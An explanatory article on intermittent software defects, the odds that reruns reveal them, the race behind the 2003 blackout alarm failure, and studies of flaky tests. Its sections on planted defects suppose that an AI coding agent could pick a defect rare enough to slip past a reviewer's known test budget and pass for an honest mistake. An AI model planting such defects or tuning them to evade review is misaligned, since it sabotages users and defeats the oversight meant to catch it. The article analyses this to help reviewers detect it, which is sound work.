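# Intermittent software defects as sabotage: races, leaks and slowdowns that tests rarely reveal

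## Intermittent defects and the odds that a test reveals one

An intermittent defect is a fault in a program that causes a visible failure in only some runs of the same code on the same input. Examples include crashes that nobody can reproduce and results that are wrong once a month. Leaks that crash a program only after weeks of uptime, and slowdowns too small to distinguish from normal timing variation, are similarly hard to detect. Most of these defects are presumably accidents, but a person or AI coding agent with permission to change the code could also plant one on purpose, and whoever later sees the failure could mistake it for ordinary software unreliability. How likely such sabotage is to succeed depends first on how likely a test is to reveal the failure.

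### A counter that loses updates

Threads are sequences of instructions that a program runs side by side over the same memory. The Arpaci-Dusseau textbook chapter *Concurrency* (2021) uses a program in which two threads each add 1 to a shared counter ten million times, so the counter should end at 20,000,000. The addition is one short line of source code, but the processor carries it out in three steps: it loads the counter's value from memory into the thread's private register, adds 1 there, and stores the result back. The operating system may switch from one thread to the other between any two of these steps. Programmers call the resulting order of steps an interleaving, or a schedule. Here are two interleavings that start with the counter at 50.

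| Step | Order that loses an update | Counter | Order that keeps both | Counter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A loads 50 | 50 | A loads 50 | 50 |
| 2 | A adds 1, holds 51 | 50 | A adds 1, holds 51 | 50 |
| 3 | B loads 50 | 50 | A stores 51 | 51 |
| 4 | B adds 1, holds 51 | 50 | B loads 51 | 51 |
| 5 | B stores 51 | 51 | B adds 1, holds 52 | 51 |
| 6 | A stores 51 | 51 | B stores 52 | 52 |

An update is lost when B loads the old value before A has stored the new one, and A's store then overwrites B's. Both additions run, but the counter rises by only one. There are 20 ways to interleave two sequences of three steps, and only two of them (all of A first, or all of B first) keep both updates. The program still gets most of its additions right because the 20 orders are far from equally likely. On a single processor, an update is lost only if the processor switches between A and B within a gap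 of a few instructions. Three runs in the chapter ended at 20,000,000, 19,345,221 and 19,221,041. The first was correct, and the other two lost between 3 and 4 percent of the updates.

Any test that checks the total would catch this quickly, but the same mistake can be far harder to see. Course notes from Brown University describe a similar program with four threads, in which the compiler has replaced each thread's ten million small additions with a single addition of ten million. Each thread now passes through the dangerous gap only once. The program looks correct until someone runs it in a loop, when it eventually prints 30,000,000, or even 20,000,000, instead of 40,000,000. This version has a lower failure rate, *p*, which is the share of runs, under stated conditions, in which the defect appears.

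### Races, leaks, slowdowns and flaky tests

The counter has a race condition, a fault whose effect depends on the relative timing of two or more activities. It also has a data race, a narrower kind of fault. *Data Race Detector*, part of the Go programming language's documentation, defines a data race as two threads accessing the same variable at the same time, with at least one of them writing to it.

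The blog post *Race Condition vs. Data Race* shows that a race condition and a data race can each occur without the other, using a function that moves money between bank accounts. In one version, a lock separately protects each step of reading the balance, adding to one account and subtracting from the other. No two threads touch a balance at the same moment, so there is no data race. But if an account holds 100 and two threads each try to move 80 out of it, both can read 100, decide it is enough and subtract, leaving the account at −60. In another version, one lock covers the whole transfer, which prevents the overdraft, but each thread also sets an unprotected flag that marks the account as active. Setting the flag is a data race, though it is harmless if the bank uses the flag only to pick accounts for an evening audit.

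A tool can find data races by watching memory accesses, with no information about the software's purpose. But somebody has to know that balances must not go below zero to find the overdraft. A data-race detector can therefore find no errors in a program that still loses money.

Resource leaks and performance regressions don't depend on unlucky timing. A resource leak occurs when a program acquires memory, threads, file handles or other resources and never releases them. A performance regression is a change that makes software run slower or use more resources without changing its results.

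A flaky test both passes and fails on unchanged code. Parry, Kapfhammer and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Flaky Tests*, drew roughly this consensus definition from 76 papers, though some authors reserve the term for timing faults. The cause may lie in the test, the machine or the product, and how often it lies in the product is uncertain. Luo, Hariri and colleagues (2014), in *An Empirical Analysis of Flaky Tests*, examined 201 code changes that appeared to repair flaky tests in Apache projects; 24% of the repairs changed the code under test, and nearly all of those fixed a real bug there. Berndt, Bach and Baltes (2026), in *Flaky Tests in a Large Industrial Database Management System*, attributed only 36 of 559 repaired cases at SAP, about 6%, to defects in the application. The second figure is probably too low, because each case received a single label and a race inside the database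 could have been labelled "concurrency" instead.

### Why a defect survives its tests

With some defects the failure is simply rare per run. The optimized counter is like this, and more runs help.

Other defects cause a failure only after their effects build up. A leak of one megabyte an hour takes about 8,000 hours, or eleven months, to use up eight gigabytes of spare memory. A thousand one-minute tests, each in a fresh process, get no closer to the failure than one does. Testers can detect the leak with a longer run, or by measuring memory use while the program still works normally.

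A defect's effect can also be smaller than the noise, the variation in a measurement that the code change under test did not cause. If a piece of code takes anywhere from 95 to 105 milliseconds, a change that adds half a millisecond to every run can't be detected from any single run. Averaging many measurements can reveal it, but the number of samples needed grows steeply as the slowdown shrinks (engineers at Meta look for regressions as small as 0.005%).

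### The arithmetic of reruns

For the rare failure there is an exact answer. Suppose that each run fails with probability *p*, whatever happened in the others. One run passes with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* runs all pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of seeing at least one failure in *n* runs is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

In *A Large-Scale Dynamic Characterization of Flaky Tests in Quantum Software*, Kim, Khoramrokh and colleagues (2025) worked this out for Qiskit, a quantum computing library with rare test failures. They ran its test suite 10,000 times for each of 23 releases, and the flaky tests they found had a median failure rate of about 9 in 10,000. The table uses failure rates above and below that figure, with one in 4,000 as the example to follow.

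| Runs | *p* = 1/1,000 | *p* = 1/4,000 | *p* = 1/10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.25% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 2.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 22% | 9.5% |
| 4,000 | 98% | 63% | 33% |
| 12,000 | over 99.9% | 95% | 70% |

A defect that causes a failure in one run out of 4,000 has only a 63% chance of appearing in 4,000 runs. Those runs contain one failure on average, but sometimes they contain two or three, and 37% of the time they contain none. To detect a defect with probability *q*, a tester needs at least ln(1 − *q*) / ln(1 − *p*) runs, where *p* is the chance of failure in each run. For this defect, a 95% chance of detection takes just under 12,000 runs. If each run takes a minute, that is more than eight days of machine time for one test and one suspected defect.

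At this failure rate, about 1 in 4,000, a service that executes the faulty code a million times a day will fail about 250 times a day. A reviewer who ran the test a thousand times before release would probably have seen no failures.

The tester also does not know *p*, and allowing for that uncertainty raises the number of runs needed. Kim and colleagues consider a test that failed once in 10,000 runs. Its true failure rate could plausibly be as low as 1.8 in 100,000, and a tester who plans for that rate needs about 169,000 runs.

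If a test runs *n* times without a failure, the probability *p* of a failure per run is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. This is the rule of three, which comes from setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 5%, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who were reporting zero deaths in short series of operations, and restricted it to *n* above 30. A thousand clean runs put *p* below about one in 333, but they do not rule out a one-in-4,000 defect, which would go unseen in a thousand runs 78% of the time. Ruling it out with the same confidence takes 12,000 clean runs.

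### When the formula misleads

The rule of three requires independent events and a constant probability, according to O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, a page from a business-statistics textbook. The detection formula has the same two requirements, and software tests often meet neither.

A made-up case shows how much the spread of runs across machines can matter. A company has 20 test machines. On one of them, a defect causes a failure in one run in 200, and on the other 19 it never does, so the average failure rate is one in 4,000. If the company spreads 12,000 runs evenly over the machines, the chance of seeing a failure is 95%, as the formula predicts. If it does all 12,000 on one machine picked at random, the chance is 5%.

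Kim and colleagues note that warm file caches, processor speed and other jobs on the same machine can correlate the results of real runs. Failures then cluster, with longer clean stretches between them, and the number of runs computed from the formula is too small. Their own counts are odd in this respect, with 21 flaky tests in Qiskit release 0.45.1, none in 0.45.2 and 18 in 0.45.3. Luck is a poor explanation, because a test that fails 9 times in 10,000 has about one chance in 8,000 of passing 10,000 independent runs. Perhaps the code changed twice, or perhaps something about that batch of runs was different, but we can't tell which from the counts alone.

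Flaky tests in the same suite also often fail from a shared cause. In *Systemic Flakiness*, Parry, Hilton and colleagues (2025) reanalysed 10,000 runs of the test suites of 24 Java projects and found that 75% of the 810 flaky tests belonged to clusters that tended to fail in the same runs. The clusters averaged 13.5 tests, and the main causes were network trouble and unstable external services. Because clustered tests tend to fail together, thirteen of them give a reviewer closer to one chance of seeing the fault than thirteen separate chances.

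The other weakness is that *p* holds only for the conditions of the test. Silva, Gruber and colleagues (2023), in *The Effects of Computational Resources on Flaky Tests*, ran the tests of 52 projects 300 times under each of many limits on processor, memory, disk and network. One Java test failed 2 times in 300 on a machine with four processors and 80 times in 300 when it could use only a tenth of one processor. By the formula, ten runs would have a 6.5% chance of revealing the problem in the first setting and a 95.5% chance in the second. The failure rates of 46.5% of the flaky tests in the study shifted significantly with the available resources.

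Moving to another machine can also make the failures disappear. Leal, Silva and Teixeira (2026), in *Evaluating Shaker for Flaky Test Detection in Python Projects*, took 137 Python tests that earlier researchers had found flaky and ran each up to 100 times normally and up to 100 times under artificial load. Only 62 (45.3%) showed both a pass and a failure, and 61 passed every time. Some of the missing failures may have depended on neighbouring tests, because Leal and colleagues ran each test alone, while the earlier researchers had run whole suites. One test sent two web requests through a recording program and checked that it had recorded both. The test passed all 100 runs on the idle machine but failed 51 of 100 under load, because the check often came before the second request had been recorded. Applying the rule of three to the idle runs gives an upper limit of 3% for *p*, which may well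 be right for an idle machine, but the failure rate under load was 17 times that limit.

Loading the machine in this way is called stress testing, and it works when the fault depends on timing or scarce resources. Across all 137 tests, it detected barely more than plain repetition did, 51 against 49. Among the tests whose cause was known, the most common cause was random numbers, which load does not affect.

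### Planted defects and a limited budget

Suppose a human or AI agent with permission to change code deliberately plants a defect whose effects are rare, gradual or slight. A reviewer checks the change before its release. The reviewer may be a person, an automated pipeline, or an AI model that may run tests, and can do only a limited number of test runs.

The detection formula applies equally to planted and accidental defects, but their failure rates, *p*, may differ. Nobody chooses the failure rate of an accidental defect, and some accidental defects fail often enough for anyone to notice. An agent that plants a defect may know roughly how many times the reviewer will run the tests, and on what machines, and could choose a defect that is unlikely to fail in those runs. Failure rates measured on accidental defects could therefore be a poor guide to sabotage, and probably overestimate how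 often tests would reveal it.

A defect can make a test fail without anyone discovering the defect. Rerunning a test on the same code can reveal rare failures, but development teams mostly do it to decide whether a failure deserves attention. Berndt and colleagues report that SAP's pipeline repeats a failing test three times. At the time of Luo and colleagues' study, Google repeated a failing test ten times and labeled it flaky if it passed even once. Under that policy, a test that fails in half of all runs because of a defect would be labeled flaky 99.9% of the time. Developers also have some reason to expect a harmless explanation. Of 52,610 builds that developers reran on GitHub's testing service, 68% changed their outcome with no change to the code, according to *Understanding and Detecting Flaky Builds in GitHub Actions* (2026). Developers presumably reran builds they already suspected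 were flaky, so the share among all failures is likely to be lower.

Finding such a defect takes a failure, a person or program that does not dismiss the failure, and a successful search for the cause. Even then, the finder may not recognize the defect as deliberate. More test runs can help someone find it but hardly help them judge intent, since an unprotected counter fails in the same way whether its author was careless or malicious. Honest mistakes of this kind are also common. Concurrency was the most common cause of flakiness in the SAP data, with 130 of 559 cases, and it accounted for 39% of the cases in low-level unit tests, so tracing a failure there to a missing lock is quite ordinary. Deniability is the degree to which a planted defect, once found, can pass for an honest mistake, and a race in a large codebase has a good deal of it from the start.

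The fix is the same whether the lock was left out by mistake or on purpose, but the motive affects what the reviewer does next. After an honest mistake, the fix and perhaps a better test can be enough. If the omission was deliberate, every other change by the same agent is suspect, including those that passed all their tests, and somebody has to decide whether the agent should keep its access to the code.

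## The 2003 blackout: a race that three million operating hours did not expose

On 14 August 2003, a blackout cut off electricity to about 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario. It began in the territory of FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility whose control room had lost its alarms nearly two hours earlier. A race condition in XA/21, an energy management system made by General Electric (GE), caused the alarm failure. According to GE, XA/21 had run for more than three million hours without this fault causing a failure.

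### How the alarms stopped

An energy management system collects readings from power plants and substations and shows them to the operators who run the grid. Nobody can watch all the readings at once, so the software raises an alarm when, for example, a line disconnects or a voltage leaves its permitted range. At FirstEnergy, the alarm program stopped working shortly after 14:14, while the rest of the system kept collecting correct data. The operators could still have searched their screens to check any line, but they saw no reason to because the screens also show no new alarms when the grid is running normally.

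Mike Unum, a manager at GE Energy, explained the fault in The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug*. A coding error in one of two processes (separately running programs) let both write to a shared data structure at the same time. This corrupted the structure and sent the alarm program into an endless loop. Unum did not describe the structure, but this can happen with a linked list, in which each entry holds the location of the next. If two programs change the list at once, an entry can end up pointing back to an earlier one, and a program that tries to read to the end will loop forever.

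The official investigators reconstructed the afternoon in the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* (2004).

| Time | Computers | Grid and control room |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | Last valid alarm arrives | Nobody notices that alarms have stopped |
| 14:27 | No alarm | A line touches a tree, disconnects and reconnects |
| 14:32 | No alarm | A neighbouring utility calls about the line; FirstEnergy's operators see nothing wrong |
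| 14:41 | Main server fails and its programs move to the backup | Operators do not know |
| 14:54 | Backup server fails | Operators do not know |
| 15:05 | No alarm | A first major line hits a tree and stays disconnected |
| 15:08 | Technicians restart the main server, but the alarm program stays frozen | Operators do not know |
| 15:32 | No alarm | A second major line hits a tree |
| 15:41 | No alarm | A third major line hits a tree |
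| 15:42 | Technicians learn that the alarms are not working | An operator tells them |
| 16:06 | Alarms still not working | A fourth major line fails and the blackout spreads |

The backup server did not help because the alarm program was still stuck when it moved there. Johnson points out in *Establishing Public Policy as a Primary Cause of Engineering Failure* that the second machine ran a copy of the same software and failed in the same way. A spare server helps when hardware breaks, since two machines rarely break within fifteen minutes of each other, but here the first machine's failure caused the second's.

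The restart at 15:08 gave the technicians false reassurance. Diagnostics showed all the expected processes running, and the alarm process may well have been among them, since a program in an endless loop is still running. The technicians didn't ask the control room whether alarms were arriving. Later that day, FirstEnergy and GE concluded that only a full "cold" restart would have cleared the fault. The technicians and operators had discussed one that afternoon, but by then the operators thought the grid was too unstable to go without the system during a restart.

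### How much of the blackout was due to the race

The task force put most of the blame on FirstEnergy. The company had not adequately studied its system's weaknesses, had no procedure to ensure operators knew whether their monitoring tools worked, and had let trees grow too close to its lines. The first three major lines to fail were carrying 44%, 88% and 93% of their emergency ratings, so they were not overloaded. The task force also blamed the regional organizations that should have provided a second view of the grid. At one of them, an engineer had switched off the automatic run of an analysis program to fix a problem and had forgotten to switch it back on before going to lunch.

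The North American Electric Reliability Council, the industry's standards body, did not count "the alarm processor failed" as a cause, because its report, *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), traced every cause to the decisions of people and organizations. The first cause it listed was that FirstEnergy had no system for detecting a failure of the alarms.

Working alarms would have told the operators about the first lasting line failure at 15:05, leaving them about 40 minutes to act, though the alarms would not have kept the lines off the trees. By 15:46, according to the task force, only cutting off at least 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron might still have prevented the blackout, and even that might have been too late. The race therefore probably deprived FirstEnergy of its best chance to contain the trouble, though operators who had missed so many warnings by telephone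 might have missed the alarms too.

### Eight weeks to reproduce a failure

About half a dozen GE employees worked with FirstEnergy and outside consultants to find the fault. The alarm program contained about a million of XA/21's roughly four million lines of code. In Electricity Forum's *Software bug contributed to blackout*, FirstEnergy's spokesman described weeks of reading through code and data. Unum said the team reproduced the crash in a GE laboratory in Florida, where they had to slow the system by inserting delays into the code while feeding it alarms. They identified the race about eight weeks after the blackout and found that it could occur only within a window of milliseconds.

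A made-up example shows why delays help expose a race. Suppose program A takes 2 milliseconds to update a shared structure, and program B writes to the same structure once every ten seconds, at times unrelated to A's updates. The chance that B writes during any one of A's updates is 2 in 10,000, so a tester needs about 15,000 updates for a 95% chance of seeing a collision. If the tester inserts a half-second pause in the middle of A's update, each update takes 502 milliseconds and the chance of a collision rises to about 5%, so 59 updates are enough for the same 95% chance.

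The pause exposes a fault that was already in the program. As with the shared counter, the operating system could always have switched to B at that moment, but the pause makes that switch common. If A had locked the structure properly, B would have waited until A finished, however long that took.

The position of the pause matters, because a pause between two of A's updates would leave the window at 2 milliseconds. Slowing the whole program can also work if alarms keep arriving at their original rate, because each update then takes up more of the time between alarms.

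In the autumn of 2003, GE sent a patch to all its XA/21 customers, more than 100 utilities around the world. In February 2004, the industry ordered FirstEnergy to apply every known fix needed for reliable operation, "particularly to correct the alarm processor failure" (quoted in ADTmag's *Dont shoot the developer*, 2004). FirstEnergy had already installed the patch by then.

### What three million hours can prove

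Unum said GE had tested exhaustively and had used outside testers. The company also had more than three million hours of online operation "in which nothing had ever exercised that bug". He doubted that more testing would have revealed it.

Three million hours is about 342 years, so the figure is presumably a total across many customers. By the rule of three, if no failure occurs in that many hours, the failure rate is below about one per million hours, with 95% confidence. A hundred systems running all year accumulate 876,000 hours, so with that many in use, GE could not rule out up to 0.9 failures a year among its customers. At the same rate, a single utility would have one failure in 114 years, so the record could reasonably have reassured FirstEnergy.

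The calculation also treats the fault as equally likely in every hour, which is a poor assumption. FirstEnergy's spokesman said that an unusual combination of events and alarm conditions had triggered it. Two programs can collide over a data structure only when both are using it, and alarm software is presumably busiest when many alarms arrive close together. If a collision needs two alarms within a few milliseconds, the number of chances for one grows with the square of the alarm rate. One minute at a hundred times the usual rate contains as many close pairs as 10,000 ordinary minutes, or about a week. The XA/21 fault probably needed something more specific than two close alarms, which would make ordinary hours even weaker evidence.

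It isn't clear that a burst of alarms arrived at 14:14, since the first line failure came 13 minutes later. But a power plant near Cleveland had shut down at 13:31 and voltages were already falling, so the mix of alarms may well have been unusual. Suppose one hour in a thousand is stressful enough to trigger the fault. Three million operating hours then include only 3,000 that test for it. Even if none of those hours produced a failure, the rate could still be as high as one per thousand stressful hours, which are also the hours when operators most need their alarms.

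The claim that nothing had ever triggered the bug is also uncertain because an earlier occurrence might have gone unrecognized. FirstEnergy's staff told the task force that the alarm program had failed before, but never in this way. GE needed eight weeks to explain a failure that had contributed to a historic blackout. If the same race had frozen the alarms at another utility on a calm day, and a cold restart had fixed them, the staff might never have reported it or looked for the cause. The bug could therefore have caused one or two earlier failures instead of none.

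Unum was probably right that more testing of the same kind would not have helped much. If the fault appears once in three million hours, testers need about nine million hours, or more than a thousand machines running for a year, to have a 95% chance of seeing it. A different kind of testing, with delays added in the laboratory, exposed the fault within weeks, although the GE team already knew that the alarm program had locked up and roughly what had been happening on the grid at the time. Testers before the release would have had to choose where to put delays in a million lines of code. Later tools address this problem by adding load and delays systematically or by controlling the order in which threads run.

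### Neumann's objection

Peter Neumann, a computer scientist at SRI International, told The Register that the industry was not learning from its mistakes. He mentioned the 1990 collapse of AT&T's telephone network, which started from a small software flaw, and the 1980 collapse of the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. He believed that the makers of critical systems were ignoring extensive research on building robust software, and that the failures came from a lack of discipline in design, development and operation.

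On this race, Neumann's objection is stronger than Unum's defence. If the design lets only one program write to a data structure at a time, the width of the timing window no longer matters and nobody has to find the race by testing. But this works only if every programmer follows the rule everywhere. Unum's description of a coding error in one of the processes suggests that XA/21 may have had such a rule and that one program broke it. A person or tool would then have had to check a million lines of code for violations.

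Better operating practices might have helped even with the race still in the code. The task force noted that an alarm system can be set up to warn operators when it stops working, and that FirstEnergy's was not. The absence of alarms could also have revealed the failure. NERC estimated that on a typical day scores of routine alarms would have arrived in the 90 minutes or so before the operators became suspicious. Assuming 40 alarms per 90 minutes, arriving independently, a 20-minute gap would happen by chance about once in eleven days. A program that warned the operators after 20 minutes without an alarm would have done so at about 14:34, half an hour before the first major line failed for good.

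Real alarms come in clusters, so a warning based on silence would go off falsely more often than that. Sending a test alarm through the system every minute would avoid the problem. Either check would work equally well against a race, some other bug or a planted defect, because it detects the loss of alarms whatever the cause.

### Suspicion of a worm

Some people suspected an attack at first. A message attributed to al-Qaeda claimed responsibility, and Blaster, a worm that infected Windows computers, had begun spreading three days before the blackout. In January another worm, Slammer, had taken down monitoring computers at one of FirstEnergy's nuclear plants. XA/21 did not run on Windows, so Blaster could not have infected it, but GE did not immediately rule out that the worm had played some part.

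The task force's security group found no evidence that a worm or any malicious person had contributed to the blackout, and described the software failure as "not linked to malicious activity". The group relied on interviews, site visits, law-enforcement and intelligence information, and a study of how the Blaster worm spread. It decided it did not need to analyse the logs of the energy management systems or the change management logs, which record a company's changes to its systems. Its evidence was therefore stronger against a worm or an outside attack than against a deliberate coding error.

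Still, the fault was much more likely an accident than sabotage, and there was little reason to suspect the programmer. Failing to protect shared data is a common mistake, and this one did no known damage until an unusual set of alarms triggered it. The consequences were so serious because FirstEnergy had neglected its trees and did not check its alarms. Nobody could have planned the blackout around such a fault, although a saboteur who only wanted the alarms to fail at some point would not have needed to.

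## Running Java test suites 4,000 times: what reruns detect and what they hide

GE's engineers knew that a failure had occurred and had weeks to reproduce it. Someone reviewing a change before release has neither advantage, and the obvious approach is to rerun the tests many times. Lam, Winter and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Reproducibility and Characteristics of Flaky Tests Through Test Reruns*, measured how well this works on open-source Java software. They ran the test suites of 44 modules 4,000 times each and found 107 flaky tests in 26 of the modules.

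A module is part of a Java project with its own test suite. The researchers picked modules in which an earlier tool, iDFlakies, had already found flaky tests, so the 26 out of 44 doesn't measure how common flaky tests are in Java generally. They split each module's runs into 40 batches of 100 and started every batch on a fresh virtual machine. In 20 of the batches, the test runner ordered the test classes (groups of related tests) by details of the file system, which differ between machines. In the other 20, the researchers fixed one order, reverse alphabetical, so each suite ran in up to 21 orders. They then ran each of the 107 flaky tests alone another 4,000 times. The experiment took 2,148 hours of processor time, or about 90 days.

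### Failure rates from one in 4,000 to one in two

On average, a flaky test failed in 2.7% of suite runs, but seven tests that failed in 10% or more raise that average. The median was below 0.5%, and the rarest failures appeared once in 4,000 runs. The study probably missed other tests that fail this rarely, since such failures often don't appear in 4,000 runs. Most reviewers would run a suite far fewer times, and in 100 runs they would have a 39% chance of seeing a failure that occurs in 0.5% of runs.

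Lam and colleagues also traced by hand why 28 tests failed intermittently, which took about a day for the first test in each new class. Five of these tests show how much the failure rate can depend on what ran before.

| Test | Fails in its suite | Fails alone | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry test in Riptide | 10.9% | 39.1% | A server starts slowly unless earlier tests have warmed up the code |
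| Slow-log test in Luwak | 0.8% | 68.2% | Alone, the test must create threads that earlier tests would have left ready |
| Three network tests in Noxy | 49–50% | 0% | The tests mark network ports as taken and never free them |
| Clock test in Hutool | 0.1% | 1.5% | Two readings of the clock sometimes fall in different seconds |
| Time-series test in Timely | 2.7% | 3.0% | The test fails during about 95 seconds of every hour |

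The Riptide test has to start a server and finish within 1.5 seconds. Java programs speed up as they run because a just-in-time compiler translates frequently used code into faster machine code. If earlier tests have run the server code enough, the test takes about one second and passes. Otherwise it takes about 1.5 seconds and often misses the limit. The test's failure rate ranged from 0% to 20.1% depending on which tests came first. For a 95% chance of seeing the failure, a developer needs 26 runs of the whole suite, but only seven much shorter runs of the test alone.

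A suspect test can also stop failing when it is run alone. When each of the 107 tests was run alone 4,000 times, 53 never failed, 4 always failed, and only 50 both passed and failed. Of those 50, 28 failed more often alone than in the suite, and 19 failed less often. If a test passes alone, that is therefore weak evidence that its failure in the suite was a fluke.

The Noxy tests contain a small resource leak. Each run of a test creates a file to mark a port as taken, nothing deletes the files, and the tests can use only 152 ports. After 50 runs of the suite, the three tests have taken 150 of them. In the 51st run two tests pass and one fails, and from the 52nd run all three fail. The measured failure rate was about 50% because the researchers replaced the machine after every 100 runs. If they had replaced it after every 50 runs, the rate would have been zero, and after every 1,000, about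 95%. When run alone, each test took only 100 ports before the machine was replaced, so it never failed. Some commercial testing services start every suite run on a fresh machine, where the leak would never cause a failure.

### Many orders with few runs each

Lam and colleagues advise developers looking for flaky tests to use many test orders, with few runs of each. Of the 98 tests that ran in more than two orders, 70 had failure rates that differed significantly between orders, and the median test failed in only 19% of its orders.

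Spreading runs across different test orders improves the chance of seeing a failure. Suppose a defect can cause a failure in one order out of five, and does so in 5% of the runs in those orders, so the average failure rate is 1%. A reviewer who picks one order and runs it 100 times has about a 20% chance of seeing a failure, because four out of five orders can't produce one. A reviewer who runs 100 different orders once each has a 63% chance, for the same machine time.

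The evidence that order caused the failures is weaker than it appears from these numbers. Many of the 107 tests failed only a few times, and a test that fails once in 4,000 runs fails in only one order, whatever the cause. Order also varied along with other conditions, since most of the orders came from a single batch, on one virtual machine, at one time of day. Failures of the Timely test, for example, depend on the clock, so they would cluster in whichever batch was running at the wrong minute and can look like an effect of order. The hand inspection is more convincing. It confirmed an effect of order in 21 of the 28 tests, found none in four, and left three unclear.

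Spreading the runs over different test orders, machines and times of day protects a reviewer whichever of the three explanations is correct, much as it protected the company with one bad machine out of 20.

### How retries let defects through

More runs give more chances to see a failure, but when a pipeline retries a failed test to decide whether the failure matters, each added retry makes it less likely to block the change. The pipeline blocks the change only if the first run and every retry fail. If each run fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of that with *k* retries is *p*ᵏ⁺¹.

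| Failure rate *p* | Blocked with no retry | 3 retries | 5 retries | 10 retries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 96% | 94% | 90% |
| 90% | 90% | 66% | 53% | 31% |
| 50% | 50% | 6% | 1.6% | 0.05% |
| 10% | 10% | 0.01% | 0.0001% | about 1 in 100 billion |

SAP's pipeline retries a failed test three times, and Google's retried ten times. With ten retries, a defect has to cause a failure in about 94% of runs before the pipeline has an even chance of blocking it.

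A reviewer who did all eleven runs and investigated any failure would notice a defect with a 50% failure rate 99.95% of the time. A pipeline that needs only one pass in those eleven runs would let the defect through just as often.

Teams have a good reason for accepting this. In the 26 modules with flaky tests, those tests caused an average of 5.4% of suite runs to fail. At that rate, a team that required eleven clean runs would block about 46% of its changes for unrelated reasons.

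Lam and colleagues studied how many retries a team needs to recognise a flaky failure. For each test they recorded the longest burst of consecutive failures. It was five or less for 87.8% of the tests and seven or less for 90.6%, while most of the rest had bursts of about 50 or 100. They concluded that five retries are usually enough and that Google's ten were hard to justify, since the last few rarely change the result. They counted retries as successful if one produced a pass, which makes sense for tests already known to be flaky, but that pass is misleading if the product has an intermittent defect. Using five retries instead of ten would help a little, but a defect with a 50% failure rate would still get through more than 98% of the time.

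The formula is too pessimistic when failures come in bursts. If a quick test fails at a bad moment in the hour, as in Timely, ten immediate retries may all fail too, and the pipeline will block the change. Whoever investigates an hour later is likely to see the test pass.

Retries do less harm if the pipeline records first-run failures. Suppose a test passes its first run in 1,000 consecutive builds and then fails it in ten of the next 20. Retries may have let all 20 builds through, but the record shows that something changed, and roughly when. Leal and colleagues cite a six-year study of 26 projects in which 85% of flaky tests were already flaky when developers first wrote them or when they directly modified them. A test that becomes flaky although nobody has touched it is therefore less common and more suspicious, and a new defect in the product is one possible cause.

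A very rare failure also tends to appear too late for the reviewer to connect it to the change that introduced the defect. If a team runs its suite 100 times a day, a defect with a failure rate of one in 4,000 takes 40 days on average to cause its first failure. By then the change under test is probably somebody else's, and that developer is right to say it didn't cause the failure. Some tools automate this reasoning. DeFlaker, which Leal and colleagues describe, labels a failure as probably flaky if the failing test ran none of the recently changed code. On 96 Java projects it had a false-alarm rate of only 1.5%. But if a defect first causes a failure after 40 days, the code that contains it no longer counts as recently changed.

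### Adding load

If plain repetition is too slow, a tester can try to make flaky tests fail more often. Shaker, a tool that Denini Silva and two colleagues introduced in 2020, runs each test while other programs compete with it for processor time and memory. It cycles through four settings, one of which keeps a processor 61% busy and uses 73% of the available memory. According to Leal and colleagues, Shaker detected 95% of 75 flaky tests from 11 Android apps, while plain reruns with the same budget detected 37.5%.

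That advantage almost disappeared in Leal and colleagues' own trial on Python tests, where many of the failures came from random numbers. They offer two other explanations: Python's interpreter normally lets only one thread run Python code at a time, which leaves less room for races, and the four load settings had been tuned for Java and Android. The load also cut short the runs of 18 of the 137 tests, compared with three under plain reruns. So Shaker's result is some reason to add load when looking for a possible race in a Java service, but a team working in Python should expect less benefit from load.

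Load can also cause failures that don't matter to the reviewer. One Python test starts a timer, sleeps for a second and checks that the timer reads within ten milliseconds of one second. It passed all 100 runs on an idle machine but failed 6 out of 100 under load, because it woke late when the processor was busy. Nothing is wrong with the timer, but a reviewer has to read the test to find that out.

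A reviewer can also limit a test's resources directly, instead of making other programs compete for them. Silva and colleagues found that processor time mattered more than memory, and much more than disk or network speed. Failures became more likely with less than one processor or less than one gigabyte of memory. Few tests were flaky in only one of the restricted settings, so a reviewer could try a handful of settings instead of all of them. Silva and colleagues' Java test that failed in about 27% of runs with a tenth of a processor also appears in Lam and colleagues' data. There, on machines with two processors, it failed in 0.7% of suite runs and 4.2% of solitary runs.

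It is less clear whether processor shortages cause flaky failures under ordinary conditions. *On the Impact of Hitting System Resource Limits on Test Flakiness* (Leinen, Perathoner and Pretschner, 2024) ran 232 user-interface tests from 20 macOS projects 30 times each with no added load, and recorded processor use ten times a second. Runs of the 23 flaky tests spent an average of 29% of their time at full processor use, compared with 9% for the other tests. But among the flaky tests, failing runs spent less time at the limit (25%) than passing runs (34%), the opposite of what the researchers expected.

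The researchers suggest that large tests may be both busier and flakier. The surprising comparison between passes and failures also pools the runs of all 23 tests, so its result could arise if the tests that failed most often used little processor time. When the researchers classified the 23 tests by hand, they attributed the failures to the platform, screen layout or test tools, and none to timing, so the study provides little evidence about whether load exposes races.

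### Inserting delays

FlakeRake, a tool for Java, automates the search for places to insert delays like those that exposed the XA/21 race. Rahman, Massey and colleagues, in *Automatically Reproducing Timing-Dependent Flaky-Test Failures* (2024), describe how it works:

1. FlakeRake runs the test five times and lists every place where a thread does something related to timing, such as taking a lock, reading the clock or using the network. An average test has about 76 of these.
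2. It inserts a pause at all of the places and runs the test again. The pause is five seconds the first time a thread reaches the place and halves with each later visit, so that loops don't take forever.
3. If the test fails, FlakeRake splits the list in half and tries each half, and continues until it has a small set of pauses that still causes the failure.
4. It repeats the test five times with those pauses and keeps the result if the same failure appears at least three times.

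One of the tests checks that Logback, a logging library, sends an email after an error. A second thread sends the email, and the test waits up to five seconds for it. This test had failed once in 10,000 runs of its suite and never in 10,000 runs on its own. With a pause added just before the second thread sends the email, the test failed in all 10,000 runs.

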